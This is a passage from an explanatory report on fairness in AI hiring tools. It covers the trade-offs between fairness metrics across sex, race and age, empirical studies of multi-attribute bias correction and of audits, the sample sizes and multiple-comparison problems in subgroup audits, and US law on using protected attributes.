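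The tool was already biased against women before the correction. Within each age group, it selected women at three-quarters of the rate for men, both before and after. Most of the older applicants were men, so the age penalty fell mainly on men and hid the penalty on women.

A maker who looked at all four subgroups could have selected 32 per cent of each, making both ratios 1.00. Adding race would only increase the number of subgroups. A maker can therefore always equalise selection rates by sex, race and age together, for example with a lottery, but doing so is difficult when the employer also wants the tool to find good workers.

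### What no model can do

Suppose that, according to the employer's records, 50 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones are qualified. A perfect classifier would select every qualified applicant and nobody else. Its true-positive rate would be 1 and its false-positive rate 0 in both age groups, so it would satisfy equalised odds. But it would fail the four-fifths rule, because it would select older applicants at 0.6 times the rate for younger ones.

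Because real tools make errors, the conflict extends to calibration. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied scores that state a probability, such as 0.7 for a 70 per cent chance that someone is qualified. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and the average score of unqualified people is also the same in both groups. The last two conditions are a version of equalised odds for scores. The three researchers proved that all the conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

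The proof is short. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $s_1$ the average score of its qualified members and $s_0$ that of its unqualified members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,s_0 + p\,s_1 = p.$$

If qualified applicants have an average score of 0.7 in both age groups, unqualified applicants must average 0.30 in the younger group and about 0.13 in the older group. This difference breaks one of the conditions. The only values of $s_0$ and $s_1$ that fit both base rates are 0 and 1, which describe perfect prediction.

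The theorem applies however the scores are produced, even if a recruiter estimates the probabilities by hand. It also applies to more than two groups. A tool covering 28 subgroups could meet all the theorem's fairness conditions only if the base rate were the same in all 28 or the tool predicted perfectly.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Her version uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which in hiring is the share of selected applicants who are in fact qualified. If TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then in any group

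$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

Suppose the tool selects 75 per cent of qualified applicants in each age group, and 75 per cent of those it selects in each group are qualified. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 25 per cent for younger applicants and about 11 per cent for older ones. A tool that selects some qualified and some unqualified applicants can't equalise all three quantities while the base rates differ.

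Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, among whom the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differed, COMPAS could not meet both its maker's definition of fairness and ProPublica's.

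Strict equality is impossible in such a case, but a rough compromise may be possible. To equalise the false-positive rates and keep the predictive value the same for both groups, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova found, however, that a wide range of error rates became available once the predictive values could differ by as little as 0.05. A developer could reach such a compromise by setting a separate cut-off for each group, if the law allowed it. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

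A tolerance can also favour a less accurate tool. A tool can meet both the four-fifths rule and equalised odds for the two age groups only if it selects unqualified applicants at least a third as often as qualified ones. A tool that selects 75 per cent of qualified applicants and 25 per cent of unqualified ones would select half of the younger applicants and 40 per cent of the older ones, a ratio of exactly 0.80. The perfect classifier has a ratio of 0.60 and fails the four-fifths rule, so an employer held to both standards would have to prefer the first tool, even though it is wrong about a quarter of all applicants.

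The theorems concern several metrics at once, so they don't rule out using a single metric for every attribute. A legislature could choose demographic parity or equalised odds, and some model would satisfy it for every subgroup. But a model that satisfied it might have to fail other reasonable tests of fairness, and how badly it failed them would depend on the attribute.

### Why the choice of metric may matter for age but not for race

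Suppose that 40 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants are qualified. The perfect classifier selects 40 per cent of each group, so its impact ratio for race is 1.00. An imperfect tool that selects 75 per cent of the qualified applicants and 25 per cent of the unqualified applicants in each group selects 45 per cent of each group overall, and two-thirds of those selected in each group are qualified. When base rates are equal, groups with equal error rates also have equal selection rates and equal predictive values.

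The employer therefore gives up nothing by choosing one of these metrics over another for race, but gives up a good deal for age. Even to reach an age ratio of 0.80, the maker of the perfect classifier would have to reject a quarter of the qualified younger applicants, accept one in seven of the unqualified older ones, or do some of each. Under equalised odds, the tool would pass with an age ratio of 0.60, and a US employer might be able to defend that gap as the result of a reasonable factor other than age.

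Equal base rates remove the conflict between the metrics, but they do not make a model fair. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when base rates are equal, one way to meet all their conditions is to give everyone the same score, which would not help an employer choose between applicants. A more informative score that meets the conditions may exist, but the developer still has to find it.

Base rates can also be equal across the groups for each attribute but differ across combinations of attributes. Suppose four subgroups are the same size, and 40 per cent of older men and younger women are qualified, but only 20 per cent of older women and younger men. The base rate is then 30 per cent for each sex and each age group. A perfect classifier would show no gap by sex or by age, but its worst-subgroup ratio would be 0.50 (20/40). These conflicts will therefore arise more often under a standard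 that covers every combination than under one that covers only single attributes.

### Base rates come from records

So far this section has used the employer's records to decide who is qualified, but those records may reflect discrimination. Suppose half of the applicants in each age group would do the job well, but supervisors recognise good work in only 60 per cent of the older people who do it. The recorded base rates would then be 50 per cent for younger applicants and 30 per cent for older ones, as before. A tool that predicted the ratings perfectly would appear to make no errors, yet it would reject 40 per cent of the older applicants who would do the job well.

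If the records in this example were accurate, a model could have both equal error rates and equal selection rates. Chouldechova raised the same problem with crime records. Her data recorded rearrests rather than offences, and American police had cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, any comparison of error rates may be misleading.

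No formula can determine how much of a recorded difference is real. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) leaves that judgement to the people affected by a system or responsible for it, who give a weight to each of eight metrics. Each metric is a ratio that can take 0.8 as its threshold. The metrics differ in whether they compare individuals or groups, whether they treat existing differences as merit or as the result of systemic disadvantage, and whether they cover all applicants or only the qualified. Weighting them is a sensible way to reach a compromise, but "a ratio of at least 0.8" can then mean any of eight different requirements.

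### What happened when researchers corrected one attribute

The theorems describe what is possible with ideal methods, so how much damage a correction does in practice has to be measured by experiment. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early results in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They used five public data sets on income, reoffending, credit-card default and use of health care, each with two protected attributes. They trained four kinds of model on each data set, applied 11 correction methods to one attribute at a time, and measured the effect on the other attribute with three fairness metrics. They ran every experiment 20 times.

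On average, the methods widened the gap on the ignored attribute in 57.5 per cent of scenarios, and the worst method did so in 88.3 per cent. The average is not far above the rate of about half that chance alone would produce if a correction had no systematic effect on the other attribute. Two of the methods came close to half, at 49.2 and 54.2 per cent, and caused large, statistically significant damage in fewer than 3 per cent of scenarios. The rate of large damage is better evidence of harm, at 29.1 per cent of scenarios across the 11 methods and 69.2 per cent for the worst.

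Reject option classification, one of the harmful methods, changes the model's least certain decisions by accepting members of the disadvantaged group and rejecting members of the advantaged one. Where both women and non-white people do worse, the uncertain cases tend to be white women and non-white men, who have one advantage and one disadvantage each. A correction for sex then accepts the white women and rejects the non-white men, which widens the gap by race.

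The damage was most common in the only data set that included age, which covered 30,000 credit-card customers. Correcting for sex widened the age gap in 84.1 per cent of scenarios, and correcting for age widened the sex gap in 76.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections do more harm when people advantaged on one attribute tend to be disadvantaged on the other. The invented example at the start was such a case, since most of the women were young.

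Their evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between sex and age was only −0.07 in the credit-card data, compared with −0.41 in the invented example. Two health-care data sets had almost identical correlations, but correcting for sex worsened fairness by race in 74.2 per cent of scenarios in one and 48.5 per cent in the other. Chen and colleagues also list default as the favourable outcome in the credit-card data, so a method that gave a disadvantaged group more favourable outcomes would have predicted default for more of its members. The result is a reason for caution about sex and age, but it does not establish that age is harder to combine with other attributes.

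Later work suggests that much of the damage comes from particular methods. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, tested seven methods on the same five sources of data with six kinds of model. Two methods that add synthetic records to the training data roughly doubled the selection-rate gap on the ignored attribute, with increases of 97.2 and 110.5 per cent. The other five changed its gaps by less than 5 per cent on average. (An average can hide increases in some scenarios that decreases in others cancel out.)

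One of those five was Xiao and colleagues' own method, Correlation Tuning. To correct for sex, it changes the recorded sex to female for some of the men in the training data who had the favourable outcome, which weakens the correlation between sex and outcome. The version that searches for the best number of changes cut the selection-rate gap on the corrected attribute by 46.9 per cent and changed the gap on the ignored attribute by only 0.4 per cent. Correcting one attribute therefore does not have to harm another.

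### What happened when they corrected several

A developer can correct a model for two attributes in turn or together. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, compared the two approaches on the records of 10,673 patients in treatment for substance use. Their model predicted which patients would fail to complete treatment. They trained it for accuracy, then adjusted it to narrow the gaps by race and sex, with a penalty meant to preserve the gains from earlier steps. The table gives the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so zero would mean equalised odds.

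| Correction | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Race only | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| Sex only | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Race, then sex | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Sex, then race | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Both at once | 0.027 | 0.035 |

Correcting for one attribute slightly widened the gap on the other. Correcting for one after the other narrowed both gaps in either order, though the attribute corrected first ended up with the smaller gap. Wang and Yang prefer correcting for both at once because the results are more balanced.

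The data are too limited to rank the three approaches reliably. Only 183 non-Caucasian patients had failed to complete treatment, so the fifth of the data that Wang and Yang kept for testing would have included about 37 of them. Classifying one of those patients differently would move the race gap by about 0.014, more than the difference between the simultaneous approach and either sequence. The improvement over the uncorrected model is larger and more believable.

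Correcting for both attributes at once also made the model worse at identifying patients at risk. The share it identified fell from 80.9 to 76.5 per cent in Wang and Yang's study, although the model became better at recognising patients who would finish. The headline measure of accuracy missed this drop because the model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed. A clinic that used the model to offer extra help would therefore miss more of the patients at risk.

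Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models*, found a sharper trade-off between fairness by gender and fairness by age. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They set aside a fifth of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs for testing, divided the rest among five simulated organisations, and adapted a large pre-trained image model to detect whether each person was smiling.

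| Correction | Gender gap | Age gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.072 | 0.879 |
| Gender only | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.867 |
| Age only | 0.264 | 0.063 | 0.854 |
| Both | 0.131 | 0.052 | 0.841 |

The gaps are differences in how often the model detected a smile. Correcting for gender alone nearly eliminated the gender gap but widened the age gap by almost half. Correcting for gender and age together narrowed both gaps, but it left a gender gap of 0.131 and lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The joint correction also produced a smaller age gap than correcting for age alone, so the method could probably have found a better age-only model. In a second task, which used attractiveness labels, no correction changed the age gap much.

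How much performance a model loses when it is corrected for a second attribute varies widely by method. In 2023 experiments by Chen and colleagues, correcting for two attributes at once lowered average accuracy by 2.4 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for one. The loss on the F1-score, which gives more weight to finding the rarer outcome, rose from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. For one method, the F1 loss grew from 3.4 to 10.4 per cent, while another method, which only changes how much each training record counts, lost nothing on average.

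Only one of the data sets in these experiments covers sex, race and age together. In *Diversity Drives Fairness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used it and five others to test FairHOME, a method that does not change the trained model. For each person, FairHOME creates copies that differ only in their protected attributes, runs the model on every copy, and uses the majority decision. A 50-year-old Black woman would get the decision that the model gives most often to otherwise identical people across all combinations of sex, race and age.

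Across all six data sets and four kinds of model, FairHOME significantly narrowed the gap on single attributes in 120 of 156 scenarios and widened it in 3. Average accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.791. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model fairer on several attributes at once with little loss of accuracy.

The model improved but was still far from equal. In the dataset with all three attributes, which came from the COMPAS dispute, the largest gap between any two subgroups' rates of favourable predictions fell from 47.4 to 26.5 percentage points. FairHOME changes only the protected attributes, so any difference that comes from the rest of a person's record, such as past convictions, remains.

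Chen and colleagues also tried changing the other features that correlate with sex, race and age. Across all the data sets, this reduced the largest selection-rate gap by 61.3 per cent instead of 40.7, but the largest gap in true-positive rates by only 41.2 per cent instead of 47.8. They suspect the extra changes overcorrected or added noise. Unequal base rates could produce the same pattern, since equalising selection rates then conflicts with equalising error rates.

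### Telling a real cost from a poor method

Engineers use Pareto optimality to tell real trade-offs from poor methods. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The objectives might be accuracy and the gaps by sex, race and age. If a model is not Pareto optimal, its maker can narrow a gap or improve accuracy without making any other objective worse.

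Some of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023 achieved less fairness and accuracy than was possible. When they used one called META to correct two attributes at once, the largest selection-rate gap between subgroups grew by 0.192 and accuracy fell by 9.4 per cent. The method that changes how much each record counts narrowed the same gap by 0.030 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 per cent, so fairness did not require META's larger loss of accuracy.

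Showing that a model has reached the limit is much harder. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) describes a training method that treats accuracy and subgroup fairness as separate objectives. The method switches between ways of improving them and explores at random when it stops making progress. Its mathematical guarantee concerns models that no small change would improve on every objective at once. All Pareto-optimal models meet this condition, but so do some worse models, which a very different model might beat on every objective.

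A developer's failure to close two gaps at once seldom proves that it can't be done. If an employer told a US court that it could not narrow its sex gap without widening its age gap, the plaintiff could respond with a model that narrows the first without widening the second.

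## How large are the gaps for combined groups, and can an audit find them?

The error rates that Kong cited for face recognition come from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that label faces as male or female. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested two systems that the first study had not covered. Amazon's mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5 per cent.

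Tests of hiring software have produced no such clear result. Researchers disagree about which group does worst, and few have looked at age.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

Most of these tests use a method from labour economics. Researchers write fictitious résumés, attach names that suggest a particular race and sex, and see whether the name changes the outcome.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used language models to select résumés for a job and found that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100 per cent of cases. For race alone, Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that White-associated names were favoured in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. These percentages measure how often a group was favoured but not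 by how much, so a tool could favour the same group in almost every test even if the margin were tiny each time.

An, Huang, Lin and Tai found a different pattern, which they summarised in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). They randomly assigned experience, education and skills to about 361,000 fictitious résumés, which five language models scored from 0 to 100. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores relative to white men's.

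| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

A Black-associated name lowered a man's score by 0.303 points but raised a woman's by 0.156. If the four groups are equally large, Black applicants score only about 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average, so an auditor who checked race alone would miss most of the penalty on Black men. The effect of a Black-associated name differs between men and women by 0.459 points (the interaction term), which is larger than any single entry in the table.

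The effect on selection is modest. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35 per cent of applicants reach, Black men's chance of passing is 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's is 1.7 points higher. Black men's impact ratio against Black women is therefore about 0.91, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

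Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on whether a candidate should get a phone screen, yes or no. The race test gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white-associated names than for Black-associated ones, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. The later models either showed no significant race gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of them favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

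GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore preferred women in one experiment and men in the other. The experiments used different résumés, prompts and kinds of answer, and possibly different versions of the model. Any of these might explain the reversal, and an employer could change any of them without buying a new tool. An audit that finds no bias in a language model is thus weak evidence about a hiring product built on it. Gao and colleagues created all four combinations of race and sex but reported the race and sex gaps separately, so their results can't show whether the newer models still penalise Black men in particular.

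*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models and one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names associated with six groups: white, Black and Hispanic men and women. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a significant difference between the groups after correction for multiple tests, all of them in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In another hiring test that just missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest, with a wider spread of 4.5 points.

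One of the 34 fell below the four-fifths threshold. Claude Sonnet advanced candidates with white men's names in 50.0 per cent of decisions and those with Black women's names in 64.6 per cent, a ratio of 0.77. With 24 profiles, each judged twice, the difference is seven decisions out of 48. Morla and colleagues rightly treat this gap as a reason to look further, not as a finding about a deployed system.

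Equal scores can also come from a tool that assesses résumés poorly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found no consistent direction of bias across race and sex. It then tested them on résumés that did not fit the job or were stuffed with keywords. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased failed to tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Like a lottery, such a tool might satisfy demographic parity for every subgroup.

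Small subgroups need not limit name tests, because researchers can generate as many fictitious applicants as they like. But changing the name shows only how a tool reacts to the name. A model that marks down career breaks would give the same score to identical résumés from Emily and Greg that both include a break. It would still reject more women in practice, because more women take such breaks. Name tests therefore come closer to measuring disparate treatment than disparate impact. To measure disparate impact, an auditor needs real applicants.

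### Age and sex together

It is hard to infer age from a name, which may be one reason researchers test age less often. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience.

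The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés on a 100-point scale. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men, so neither sex nor age alone describes the result.

This is not good evidence that ChatGPT favours older applicants as such, because ChatGPT wrote the résumés and presumably gave older applicants longer careers. The difference between men and women is more informative, but Guilbeault and colleagues did not test race, since they chose names of similar ethnicity.

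Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied real applicants in Barcelona, where staff at the public employment agency search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Across about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022, overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women aged 46 to 55 had an impact ratio of 0.77.

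The pairings contained nobody aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Whatever the cause, an impact ratio cannot show their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. No one can tell how much of the gap for women aged 46 to 55 came from the software, because the vendor did not disclose how its search ranks people and the agency kept no record of the profiles the search left out.

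### Gaps that disappear in the average

The largest study of deployed hiring software concerns pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its own researchers had reported reassuring impact ratios, which Webster cites as 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants and 0.98 for women compared with men, across about 400,000 candidates.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They also examined each position separately, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

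Of the positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions had received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 and 14.7 per cent. In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern with the example of a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, which would make its averages look balanced.

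The team also combined race with sex. The impact ratio in the table is an average over positions. The last column gives the share of each group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact against that group.

| Group | Selection rate | Average impact ratio | Applications to positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black applicants | 52.5% | 0.84 | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.80 | 43.8% |
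| Black men | 52.0% | 0.81 | 35.4% |
| All white applicants | 58.3% | 0.96 | 0.8% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.91 | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 0.92 | 0.9% |

The software selected Black women slightly more often than Black men, even though the average ratio was much lower for Black women than for Black applicants as a whole. The average ratio also fell for white women and white men when the researchers split the groups by sex, probably partly because the reference group changed. The researchers compared each race with the highest of a few selection rates, and each combination of race and sex with the highest of about twice as many, which tends to be higher.

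Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. They could not determine whether the games predict job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also reported no results by age.

None of these studies measured how a hiring tool treats sex, race and age together. The closest is an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. As Bommasani and colleagues describe it, the fictitious applicants varied by race, sex and whether they were over 40. But the experiment tested whole companies, only some of which used screening software.

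### How many applicants an audit needs

Many of the 28 subgroups formed by sex, race and age will be small. Suppose that 20 older Asian women apply for a job and the tool selects 6 of them, or 30 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20}} \approx 0.20.$$

The tool's underlying selection rate for this subgroup could therefore plausibly be from 10 to 50 per cent. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many applicants.

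Comparing two subgroups is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Take a tool that selects 30 per cent of one subgroup and 24 per cent of another, which puts it exactly on the four-fifths line. Statisticians often plan a study to have 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each subgroup is

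$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.24 \times 0.76)}{(0.30 - 0.24)^2} \approx 855.$$

To find 855 applicants in each of the 28 subgroups, the auditor needs about 24,000 applicants in total if the subgroups are equally large. If one subgroup makes up only 1 per cent of applicants, the auditor needs about 85,500 to find 855 of its members. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, or about 86 per subgroup if divided evenly. With samples that small, the test would miss the gap about six times in seven.

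Finding no significant difference between small subgroups is therefore almost no evidence of fairness. If a tool passed whenever the auditor found no significant gap, employers with the fewest applicants would pass most easily.

### Why more comparisons produce more false alarms

Testing many subgroups also creates the opposite problem. A test at the 5 per cent level wrongly reports a gap in one fair comparison out of 20. If an auditor compares 27 subgroups with a reference subgroup and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

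$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75.$$

The tests are not independent, because they share a reference group. If the auditor chose that group in advance and all the subgroups are the same size, the chance is closer to one half.

The four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest selection rate as the reference, so the auditor cannot choose a reference group in advance. When subgroups are small, the highest rate is probably inflated partly by luck, and the auditor compares every other subgroup with it.

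Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant a 30 per cent chance of selection, and each of the 28 subgroups has 100 applicants. By chance alone, the highest observed rate will typically be about 39 per cent and the lowest about 21 per cent. The worst-subgroup ratio would be about 0.53, far below four-fifths. If an auditor tested every subgroup against the highest, as if that comparison group had been chosen before anyone saw the rates, the audit would report at least one statistically significant gap about 98 per cent of the time.

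Morla and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier draft of their work. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same input, and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. They then proved that the spread between the highest and lowest of several random values grows with the number of values. With normally distributed noise and no real disparity, the spread across six groups averages 2.25 times the difference between two runs. For 28 groups, the factor would be about 3.6.

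They shuffled the group labels within each set of matched résumés thousands of times to see how often chance produced differences as large as the real ones. An auditor could similarly shuffle labels among real applicants for the same job. This tests all the subgroups at once and needs no reference group. But it shows only that the labels matter somewhere among the subgroups, so a woman who wants to sue still has to show that they matter for her.

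### Remedies and what they cost

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 27 tests, each comparison has to reach the 0.19 per cent level instead of 5 per cent. This stricter level produces fewer false alarms, but the auditor also misses more real gaps unless each subgroup grows from 855 people to about 1,700.

A less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. When Bommasani and colleagues applied it, the number of positions with adverse impact fell from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. Nobody knows how many of the excluded gaps were real. The researchers point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer. A company's gap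 might therefore count in a lawsuit about one job even if it would go unreported in an audit of a thousand jobs.

An auditor can pool several years of decisions until each subgroup is large enough. If a subgroup makes up 1 per cent of applicants and each vacancy attracts 2,404 applicants, it takes about 36 vacancies to reach 855 people in that subgroup.

Pooling is reliable only if the tool treats people the same way throughout, which it may not. In Barcelona, the sex gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a five-year average would understate the gap at the start and overstate it at the end. The problem is worse for a product that switches language models. Gao and colleagues measured a race gap of 2.12 points in favour of white-associated names in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.61 points in favour of Black-associated names in GPT-4o mini. Pooling results from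 before and after such a switch would partly cancel gaps that harmed different people. Pooling across jobs has the same weakness, as the pymetrics data show.

**Hierarchical models.** These models let small subgroups borrow information from larger ones. The model predicts each subgroup's selection rate from the rates for its sex, race and age group, then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the observed rate:

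$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{observed rate} + (1-w) \times \text{predicted rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sampling error of the observed rate, and $\tau$ is how far subgroups typically differ from their predictions. Suppose the predicted selection rate for older Black women is 30 per cent, the tool selects 2 of 20, and $\tau$ is 5 percentage points. The observed rate gets a weight of about 0.19, and the estimate is 26 per cent. If the tool had selected 200 of 2,000, the weight would be 0.96 and the estimate about 11 per cent.

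This prevents many false alarms. But the prediction assumes that the effects of sex, race and age simply add up, so the model pulls estimates for small subgroups towards that additive pattern even when there is an intersectional penalty. If the tool really selects 10 per cent of older Black women, the estimate will show little of the gap until enough of them have applied. An auditor can weaken the pull by choosing a larger $\tau$, but this makes the estimates noisier.

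New York City's audit rules let auditors skip the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, though they must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. This removes the noisiest ratios, but readers then have to work out for themselves how people in those categories fared against everyone else.

**Inferring missing attributes.** All these methods require data on who belongs to which subgroup, which employers often lack. Gender was missing from 24 per cent of the Barcelona records. A common substitute for recorded race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which regulators have used in lending cases. It starts from the census's racial breakdown of people with the applicant's surname, adjusts it for the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood, and produces a probability for each racial group.

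Errors in these labels usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are actually white, and 5 per cent of those labelled white are actually Black, the measured rates become 39.5 and 32.5 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.82, and the tool passes. This calculation assumes that the tool treats mislabelled people like others of their true race. It may not, since a Black applicant from a mostly white neighbourhood is more likely to be mislabelled and may also be more likely to have the background that the tool rewards. The error could then push the measured gap in either direction.

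Errors in inferred labels compound when an audit combines attributes. If the labels are correct for 95 per cent of applicants on sex, 75 per cent on race and 90 per cent on age, and the errors are independent, the audit places only 64 per cent of applicants in the correct subgroup.

Bommasani and colleagues had no applicant names and relied only on what applicants had reported about themselves. About 62 per cent had not placed themselves in any of the four racial groups under study. An employer could try harder to persuade applicants to answer, within the legal limits on what it may ask and record.

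## May a developer use sex, race and age to correct a model?

An employer that persuades applicants to record their sex, race and age can measure the gaps between groups, but it may not be free to use the same data to close them. Suppose a hiring tool forwards everyone who scores at least 70. The pass rate is 40 per cent for men, for white applicants and for applicants under 40, and 30 per cent for women, for Black applicants and for older applicants, so all three impact ratios are 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to 67 for the group with the lower pass rate might close any of these gaps, but federal employment law allows this for older applicants and not for women or Black applicants.

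Lowering a cut-off is the most direct of four ways to use a protected attribute. The table shows how US employment law treats each.

| Use of the attribute | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a gap | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Choose the model with the smallest gap | Probably lawful before anyone relies on the results | Same as for sex, but the Justice Department disagrees | Lawful if it helps older applicants |
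| Train a model to narrow the gap | Unsettled | Unsettled | Lawful if it helps older applicants |
| Set different cut-offs | Unlawful, with a narrow exception for physical tests | Unlawful | Lawful if the lower cut-off is for older applicants |

### Measuring a gap

Title VII does not stop an employer from recording race and sex or comparing selection rates. Employers usually collect this information on a separate form that recruiters don't see. The ADEA does not forbid asking for a date of birth either, although the EEOC warns that the question may deter older applicants. Lenders have less freedom because Regulation B generally stops them from asking about race or sex, with exceptions for mortgages and for tests of their own compliance. They may ask about age.

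Federal agencies are withdrawing their requirements for some of this measurement. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that private employers with 100 or more employees must file them, at an estimated total cost of $273 million a year. The reports cover employees, not applicants, and omit age, so they cannot show how a hiring tool treats older Black women. The EEOC also plans to end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Losing these applicant records would matter more than losing the annual reports.

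Employers still have reason to keep measuring because they may need the figures to defend a lawsuit. But the figures can also help plaintiffs, so Ogletree Deakins recommends running the analysis through lawyers to keep it confidential. An employer that does so may know about a gap that rejected applicants cannot prove.

In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists reported fewer new clients for broad audits, but one had seen more interest over the past two years in analyses that combine race, gender and age. Some interested employers wanted to know whether their practices disadvantaged white men.

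### Choosing between models

Suppose a developer trains ten models on the same data. All ten predict performance equally well, but their impact ratios for women range from 0.72 to 0.88. If the developer picks the model with the highest ratio for that reason, sex has influenced the choice, but the model scores every applicant by the same rule.

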